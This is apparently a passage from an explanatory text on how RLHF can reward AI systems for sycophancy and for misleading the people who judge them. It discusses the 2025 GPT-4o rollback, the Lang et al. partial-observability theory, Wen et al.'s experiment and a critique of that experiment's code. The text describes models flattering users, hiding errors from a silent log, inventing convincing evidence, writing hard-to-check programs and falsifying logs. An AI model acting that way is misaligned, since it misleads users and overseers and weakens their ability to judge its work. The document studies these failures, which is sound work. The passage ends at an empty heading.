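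People prefer validation only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports ratings of responses to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell for sycophantic ones. They fell somewhat less for personal conflicts, where people may tolerate more validation. In most conditions, people didn't find the most flattering responses any warmer.

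Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's behaviour with what people thought of it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They instructed the "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no such instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on neutral general-knowledge questions, but they differed greatly once a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each party's side, the personas also differed in how often they told both parties that they were in the right.

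Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated that persona on five-point scales. The last two columns below show how each persona's ratings differed from the objective persona's, after statistical adjustment.

| Persona | Correct after pressure | Told both sides they were right | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
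| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate persona lowest. They rated the other three about equally, even though one of them gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Being more sycophantic than the baseline brought no detectable gain in approval. The baseline was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral.

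These results don't show that people knowingly choose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmark questions but approval in policy discussions, where there was often no correct answer. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not only its willingness to agree, so people may have rated the objective persona lower because it sounded cold. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to validate the user's opinion and mirror the user's language, without going "over the top", and people chose the agreeable version only about half the time. An assistant that contradicts people may lose approval even if extra validation earns it very little.

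In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them using a persona's feedback. A language model graded the final emails, and their quality didn't differ detectably between personas. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The emails were short and fairly easy, so a harder task might show a difference in quality.

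### How training amplifies agreement

Even an occasional preference for agreement can make a trained model much more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which a user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

The policy with the highest total reward, as an earlier section explained, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Writing k for 1/β makes a larger k mean harder optimisation. If a fraction p of the starting policy's answers agree with the false belief, optimisation changes that fraction by

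p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(kr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. After optimisation, it will agree 54% of the time with k = 1 and 76% with k = 2. If it had started at only 1%, it would agree about 3% and 7% of the time. Optimisation can amplify agreement only if the starting policy sometimes agrees.

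When optimisation is weak, only average scores matter, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the effect. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections average only 0.25, so at an optimisation strength of k = 0.5 the policy becomes more sycophantic. At k = 1 it becomes less sycophantic, because the few high-scoring corrections now get enough weight to make up for their low average. Similarly, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can make the policy more sycophantic under strong optimisation, even if corrections score higher on average.

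To connect the reward gap to people's choices, Shapira and colleagues start with the probability P that people prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They convert each P to log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], and average the results. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, the reward model will score agreement higher on average exactly when this average is positive. When the choices fit imperfectly, the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the error.

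A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining one in ten is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will score it slightly lower on average. A developer who checked only the win rate would wrongly expect agreement to score higher.

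Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may know that the user is wrong but still prefer the more supportive answer, or may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They don't test this conjecture.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement. It added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, a model trained on these rewards could become more truthful overall while becoming more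 sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

Style may explain some of that minority. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user or to be factual. The supportive answers may have been more encouraging or of a different length, and the researchers didn't control for either. Reward models respond strongly to length, so this could raise or lower the estimate.

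A follow-up test used best-of-n sampling with a separate model. Selecting from more samples made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. This confirms that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes another model's answers. But the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the result is weak evidence about how people's choices caused the gap. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

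### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives most of the detail.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

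OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reinforcement learning, which already combined several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

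OpenAI is more tentative about why the combination failed. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback likely amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general. In its first account, OpenAI was less guarded and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

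A small change in weights could plausibly have had this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward gives the flattering answer three points more. The honest answer leads by 0.2 points if the thumbs-up reward has 20% of the weight, but trails by 0.2 if it has 30%. OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. If the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues is right, it probably did contribute, since the person who clicks thumbs-up is normally the person who wrote the prompt.

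OpenAI's account of its review process is better supported. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares results, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of the evaluations required before a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

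The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Thumbs-up ratings had also become part of the training reward, so the update would have done well in the test whether it made answers more useful or only more pleasing. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that their gold model could miss errors it shared with the proxy.

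Users who liked the update in testing objected to it within days of its release. OpenAI says it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As with the goblins, one flattering answer may please a person who would find twenty tiresome, and a thumbs-up records only the reaction to one. This explanation fits the experiments in which strong flattery lowered ratings, though none of them tested repeated flattery over days.

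After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases when testers judge that a model behaves badly, even if A/B test results look good.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Replacing human raters with language models would not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which might avoid people's biases. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their pairs of answers, these models chose the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models trained on preference data chose it no more often than people did. On this test, switching from human raters to those three language models would have increased the reward for agreement.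 Newer judges may behave differently, as might a judge explicitly instructed to penalise flattery.

Sycophancy can also appear without preference training. Early measurements found it in pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at every available stage from pretraining to release, to find its source. The tests showed two kinds of sycophantic behaviour with different origins. One, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the pretrained models and present in every version that had later training.

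Later training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimisation. If a model already gives way to objections after fine-tuning, it could have learned to do so by imitating examples of helpful conversation, before anyone rewarded it for winning approval. Preference training could then amplify the habit. This is compatible with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who explain how optimisation increases sycophancy already present in the starting policy and don't try to explain where it came from.

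The two papers are harder to reconcile on the role of confidence. Shapira and colleagues expect almost no amplification when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection named an alternative answer, most models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The formula can still be right, because p measures how often the model agrees after the user has objected. A model can be sure of a fact when asked neutrally and still often agree with a user who disputes it. Testing what a model knows is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will stand by its answer.

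## What does training reward when the judge sees only part of what happened?

Many AI systems now search the web, run commands and edit files as well as write answers, and the person judging them usually sees only part of that work. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up after a web search hasn't read the pages the model read. Researchers call this partial observability. It is harder to correct than a judge's preference for flattery or long answers, because even a careful and unbiased judge can't tell apart two outcomes that look the same.

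In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when the judge sees only part of what happened. They show two ways a policy can win approval while achieving less of the intended outcome. It can lead the judge to overrate its work, or it can give up some of that outcome to keep the judge from underrating its work.

### What the judge's choices reveal

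Lang and colleagues describe a task as a sequence s of states, such as the states a computer passes through during an installation. The return G(s) is the total true reward of that sequence. If evaluators could see whole sequences and chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons would reveal every difference in return. Training needs only these differences to find the best policy.

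Under partial observability, the evaluator sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file. From this the evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have occurred, and prefers the observation with the higher expected return. The choices therefore reveal an apparent return:

G_obs(s) = sum over all sequences s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

Two sequences that produce the same log have the same apparent return, however different they are. A developer who applies ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as having seen everything, so the reward model learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G. Training then favours whatever makes the evaluator believe something good happened.

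The difference between the apparent and true returns can go either way:

Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does and use the averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but its average true return is also lower.

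On this definition, deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but the information can be worth less than what is given up to provide it. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work and would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on the report gives the adviser a fuller picture but gets less out of the meeting.

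### Why one of the two failures must occur

According to the central theorem, a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return.

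The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so this difference grows. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises, the apparently best policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return has also fallen.

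This argument would work for any proxy reward, since it doesn't depend on G_obs coming from someone's beliefs. The theorem therefore classifies failures without predicting how often they occur or how much harm they do. It also describes only the end point of perfect optimisation. It applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO) too, because DPO fits the same choices.

A policy can also fail without looking better than it is. In one of the paper's examples, the best of four actions looks the same as a disastrous one, so the judge rates both poorly. Training settles on a mediocre action, which the judge slightly underrates because it looks the same as a somewhat worse one. An audit that checked only whether a system's work was worse than it appeared would miss this failure.

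### A silent log

A hypothetical software installation shows how suspicious a judge has to be before training stops rewarding concealment. Suppose the installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error message when it fails, and the agent can add an option that hides error messages. A success is worth 1 and a visible failure −1. A concealed failure is worth −1.2, because the user also loses time discovering it.

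A judge who sees a silent log must guess whether it means success or a concealed failure. If the judge believes with probability q that it conceals a failure, silence looks worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1.2) = 1 − 2.2q

This is higher than the −1 for an open failure unless q exceeds about 0.91. So a judge who thinks four in five silent logs hide a failure still prefers silence to an error message. With q at 0.5, the three outcomes compare as follows.

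| Outcome | What the judge sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Silent log | 1 | −0.1 |
| Visible failure | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Concealed failure | Silent log | −1.2 | −0.1 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average true value of 0 and an average apparent value of −0.55. For an agent that hides them, both averages are −0.1. Training therefore favours hiding errors, although hiding them makes the user slightly worse off. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.55, so this is deceptive inflation.

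The judge in this example could be well calibrated. If the agent always hides its errors and half its installations fail, half of all silent logs come from failed installations, so q = 0.5 is exactly right. An accurate judge would discourage concealment only if more than 91% of installations failed.

Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the judge knows exactly which agent produced each log and reasons perfectly about it. In the installation example, such a judge would value a silent log at 1 if it came from the agent that shows errors and at −0.1 if it came from the agent that hides them. The first agent would then average 0 and win. But the judge would have to score identical logs differently depending on which agent produced them, and people who compare anonymous outputs can't do that.

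In the paper's own version, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log, so silence means either a hidden failure or no attempt. Compared with stopping after the drivers, success is worth 10, an open failure −5, and a hidden failure −5 − r, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of hidden failures. If CUDA is likely enough to work that the agent should try to install it, training favours hiding errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below

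5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. A stronger dislike of concealment lowers it, and with r = 5 it is 50%. If the evaluator doesn't mind concealment at all, no suspicion short of certainty makes open failure look better.

### Paying to be believed

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. In the CUDA example, suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure will value that silence at −5.4 when r = 1. The evaluator will value an open attempt that usually fails more highly, at −3.5, so training teaches the agent to make an attempt whose only benefit is to show that it isn't hiding anything.

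In another example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command prints nothing when it succeeds. A verbose option prints a long report, which the user would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long report 4, and a failure −1. The installation works half the time. When the evaluator sees no output, they can't tell whether NumPy installed quietly or the agent never tried, so the value they give to silence depends on how likely they think it is that NumPy is installed.

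| Action | True value | Apparent value with 10% trust | Apparent value with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the evaluator's trust is below 30%, training leads the agent to print the long report, which is overjustification; above 30%, it leads the agent not to install NumPy at all, which is deceptive inflation. Training doesn't favour quiet installation, the best choice, at any level of trust, because an agent that does nothing always produces the silent log, while one that tries to install NumPy may produce an error. Telling evaluators to be more or less sceptical would therefore only replace one failure with the other.

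With 90% trust, the agent that does nothing also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because its true return is lower than the best policy's and it no longer produces the quiet successes that the evaluator slightly underrates. The definition is therefore broader than its name suggests, since this agent hasn't shown the evaluator anything or given up return to convince it.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

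In these examples the evaluator reasons sensibly, but the developer misinterprets the evaluator's choices. A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could treat each judgement as a response to what the evaluator thought had happened. For the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, the developer would count the approval in favour of grasping the ball, not of placing a hand in front of it.

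The NumPy example shows how the correction works. Suppose the developer knows that the evaluator has 10% trust and can infer from the choices that silence looks worth 0.5. The value of stopping after Python follows from other logs, because the model treats a return as a sum of rewards for separate states, and some of those states also appear where the evaluator can see them. If stopping is worth 0 and a quiet success is worth x, then

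0.1 × x + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5

so x = 5, the correct value. A policy trained on the corrected values will install NumPy quietly.

This method can't always recover the true values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the option that hides errors. The feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, true values of 10 for both lead to the same choices as values of 20 for success with the option and 0 for success without it. A policy trained on the second pair would learn to hide errors, and more comparisons of the same kind couldn't rule that pair out.

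Lang and colleagues prove a general result about what remains unknown. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback determines the return function only up to a constant and an ambiguity, which they write as

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. These changes don't affect the choices. The second part, im Γ, contains every change that assigning rewards to individual states could produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes in both. It is zero in the NumPy example, but in the CUDA example it includes the change from 10 and 10 to 20 and 0.

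Correcting for the judge's beliefs can do harm when several return functions still fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would. A learning method therefore needs some further basis for choosing a safe return function from those that fit, or it needs to act cautiously while several remain possible.

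### How exact the beliefs must be

No developer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. The bound depends on the situation and becomes large when some difference in true value barely affects how things look to the evaluator.

In the NumPy example, an error may have to be very small to count as "sufficiently small". If the evaluator has 10% trust but the developer assumes 13%, the inferred value of a quiet success is 0.5 / 0.13, or about 3.8. A success with the long report is worth 4, so the policy goes back to printing the report. If the evaluator has 50% trust and the developer assumes 53%, the inferred value is about 4.7 and the policy still installs quietly. The same three-point error matters more in the first case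 because the evaluator gives little weight to the possibility that NumPy is installed, so the evaluator's choices contain little information about the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues also tested the correction in four simulations of the two installation examples, with r = 1. A simulated evaluator provided exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences. The researchers fitted one reward model in the ordinary way and another that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, then computed the best policy for each.

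| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Print the long report | Install quietly | Install quietly |

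Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four cases, and modelling the judge's beliefs corrected it in three of them. The method failed in one of the two CUDA cases, where two sets of values fit the feedback equally well. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck, so only the two NumPy results show the method working as the theory predicts.

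The experiments also varied the penalties and beliefs under ordinary RLHF to see where the learned behaviour changed. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold exactly, and the NumPy results matched it in all but four cases. These results check the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people judge logs, because the simulated evaluator followed the assumed choice rule perfectly.

### Beliefs about features

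A real computer has too many possible histories for anyone to give each one a probability. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these histories with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. The model records how strongly each feature is present and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The value of an outcome is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature.

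In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. None of the ratings then reflects an opinion about vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours them fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability, resolves this ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator rates that piece −3 and rates the code with the overlooked vulnerability 1, the same as clean, valid code. The vulnerability must then be worth −4, so the overlooked one lowers the true value of its code from 1 to −3. This correction doesn't require the evaluator to find the overlooked vulnerability, but the developer has to know that the evaluator missed it.

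More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator perceived in the examples. This gives developers a reason to include examples that evaluators can judge correctly. A few clear cases of each important feature could reduce the ambiguity more than many comparisons where evaluators miss that feature.

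The developer may not know which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that the developer can replace the true model of the evaluator with a broader one that "covers" it, meaning that the broader model can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true one allows. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model, the inferred values are correct even though the developer never identified the evaluator's features. But a broader model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so making it flexible enough to cover the evaluator's beliefs may also make it too flexible for the feedback to determine the values.

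They suggest building a broad model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, hoping that human concepts are simple combinations of what the AI model represents. They haven't tested this. The hardest part may be representing what a person would mistakenly believe after seeing an incomplete record. A developer using a model that represented only what really happened would treat approval of an apparent success as approval of a hidden failure, which is the error the method is meant to correct.

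### How well the assumptions fit people

The theory lets an evaluator hold any beliefs, but the developer must know those beliefs to make the correction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study with human participants in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. An estimate of evaluators' beliefs made early in training could therefore be wrong later, once people expect more from the system. But developers might be able to bring evaluators' beliefs closer to the truth, which would be easier than correcting for them. The paper also reports simulations in which labellers often did better when they didn't assume that the agent would act optimally.

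The theory also assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, which here means that people compare expected values according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. They consider the assumption optimistic, since less consistent judges should cause at least as many problems.

One of Lang and colleagues' examples shows that a different way of choosing wouldn't always help. An agent can aim for outcome A, B or C. C is the best, but B looks the same to the judge, and attempts at C occasionally end in A. If the judge prefers the appearance that B and C share, training favours B, which always produces it; if the judge prefers A, training favours A. No rule for choosing between appearances gives the agent a reason to aim for C. Lang and colleagues suggest giving evaluators a resource-intensive full view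 of some outcomes, which would let them distinguish B from C. They also mention letting evaluators question the system about what it did, which would help only if the answers were reliable.

Even a judge who sees everything the system did may misjudge it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from people's failure to predict what will happen after an interaction ends. A customer might read every word of a recommendation, approve of it, and regret the purchase a month later. The theory could treat the later events as a hidden part of the sequence, but a better log wouldn't help the customer, because those events haven't happened yet when the customer judges the recommendation.

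Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and not directly on what the system does. This excludes systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the money is growing. The mathematics could include such reports by treating their text as part of the state, much as the CUDA example treats hidden errors as a separate state. The theorem would still hold, but there would be much more opportunity for deceptive inflation, because an agent that can write anything in the log, rather than only hide errors, can choose the entry that looks best to the judge, whatever really happened.

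*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models on a task in which they could falsify a log. Some versions of the models believed that the grader rewarded completing the task while the organisation's leadership demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. This difference in belief had little effect on how often a model fabricated reports early in reinforcement learning, but a much larger effect late in training. The result suggests that what a late-stage model expects the grader to reward can affect whether it keeps an honest log. It doesn't show how often ordinary human feedback leads to false logs, because the experimenters had given the models these beliefs.

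## Does ordinary RLHF teach models to mislead the people who judge them?

The theory of partial observability describes what training would favour if it found the policy with the highest apparent return. Wen and colleagues tested whether real training runs make people worse judges, and presented their results in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. After RLHF, their models gave correct answers barely more often, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. Another group later examined the training code and found faults serious enough to put part of this result in doubt.

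### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with answer keys. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, from the programming benchmark APPS, a model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average). The team used PPO to train two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

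For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about such passages, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better answer. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so for programming the team imitated the way people check code. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this crude rule and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

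The team then measured approval directly on 250 questions per dataset. It hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python, after a trial round that removed careless recruits. Readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

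| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

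Readers in the task-specific setting ended up doing worse than chance, since guessing randomly between two options gives an error rate of 50%. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points while their overall approval rose by only 6, so they weren't simply becoming more agreeable. If about half the answers were right throughout, readers must also have rejected more of the right ones.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled people had driven up the average error rates. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the readers in both reading settings and for 90% of the programmers, though with only ten programmers, their increase is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

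The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could switch from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on running tests. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before RLHF was also incorrect, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

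The team also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had caught bad programs almost perfectly when other researchers deliberately trained a model to sabotage code. On the models from this experiment, it did little better than guessing, possibly because they did not represent their wrong answers as wrong. That explanation would fit the earlier point that gaming requires no intention to deceive.

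In a control reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, so a policy scored only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. They then had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. People often marked these answers "unsure", since nothing in the reward had encouraged a convincing explanation. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself, and the dispute is about whether that reward's flaws are typical of ordinary RLHF.

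### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. Their ICLR blog-track post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports the same pattern as the original, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The released model from before RLHF already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

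They traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's response, not the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could improve little except how well the policy argued for its choice.

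Chandna and colleagues regard these as major bugs and object that the paper never mentions them. The objection is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code supplied a shortened one, and the paper doesn't discuss either omission. A reader could hardly have worked out the design from the table, especially since the paper presents it as a standard RLHF pipeline.

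They then repaired the experiment. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model with a long enough context window, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had the policy reason before it answered, whereas the original policy had answered first and argued afterwards. They also told both models in the prompts that a check would mark which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

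This comparison changes several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran a third version. It kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Run | Model and prompts | Story text | Accuracy | Reward up while accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the original | Old | Cut for the policy, none for the reward model | Fell slightly | Yes |
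| Truncation restored | New | Cut for the policy, none for the reward model | Near chance | No |
| Repaired | New | Full for both | 49% → 72% | No |

The hacking didn't come back in the second row, so the missing text wasn't enough to cause it. The full text explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts had already removed the hacking, and the researchers didn't test those two changes separately. Their claim that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text therefore goes beyond their results. When discussing the ablation, they make the more defensible argument that a result is fragile if it disappears with a different model or more realistic prompts.

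Their definition of hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. A run in which accuracy stays flat doesn't count, yet Wen and colleagues reported roughly flat accuracy with rising approval. Nobody showed people the arguments from the new runs, so we don't know whether those arguments had become more misleading.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming training. Each repaired run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. They did inspect the code for the programming setting and found a milder form of the same problem. A 384-token limit cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions, and an equal limit on answers may have encouraged the dense programs that people found hard to read. In their December 2025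 version on the forum LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

### The reply

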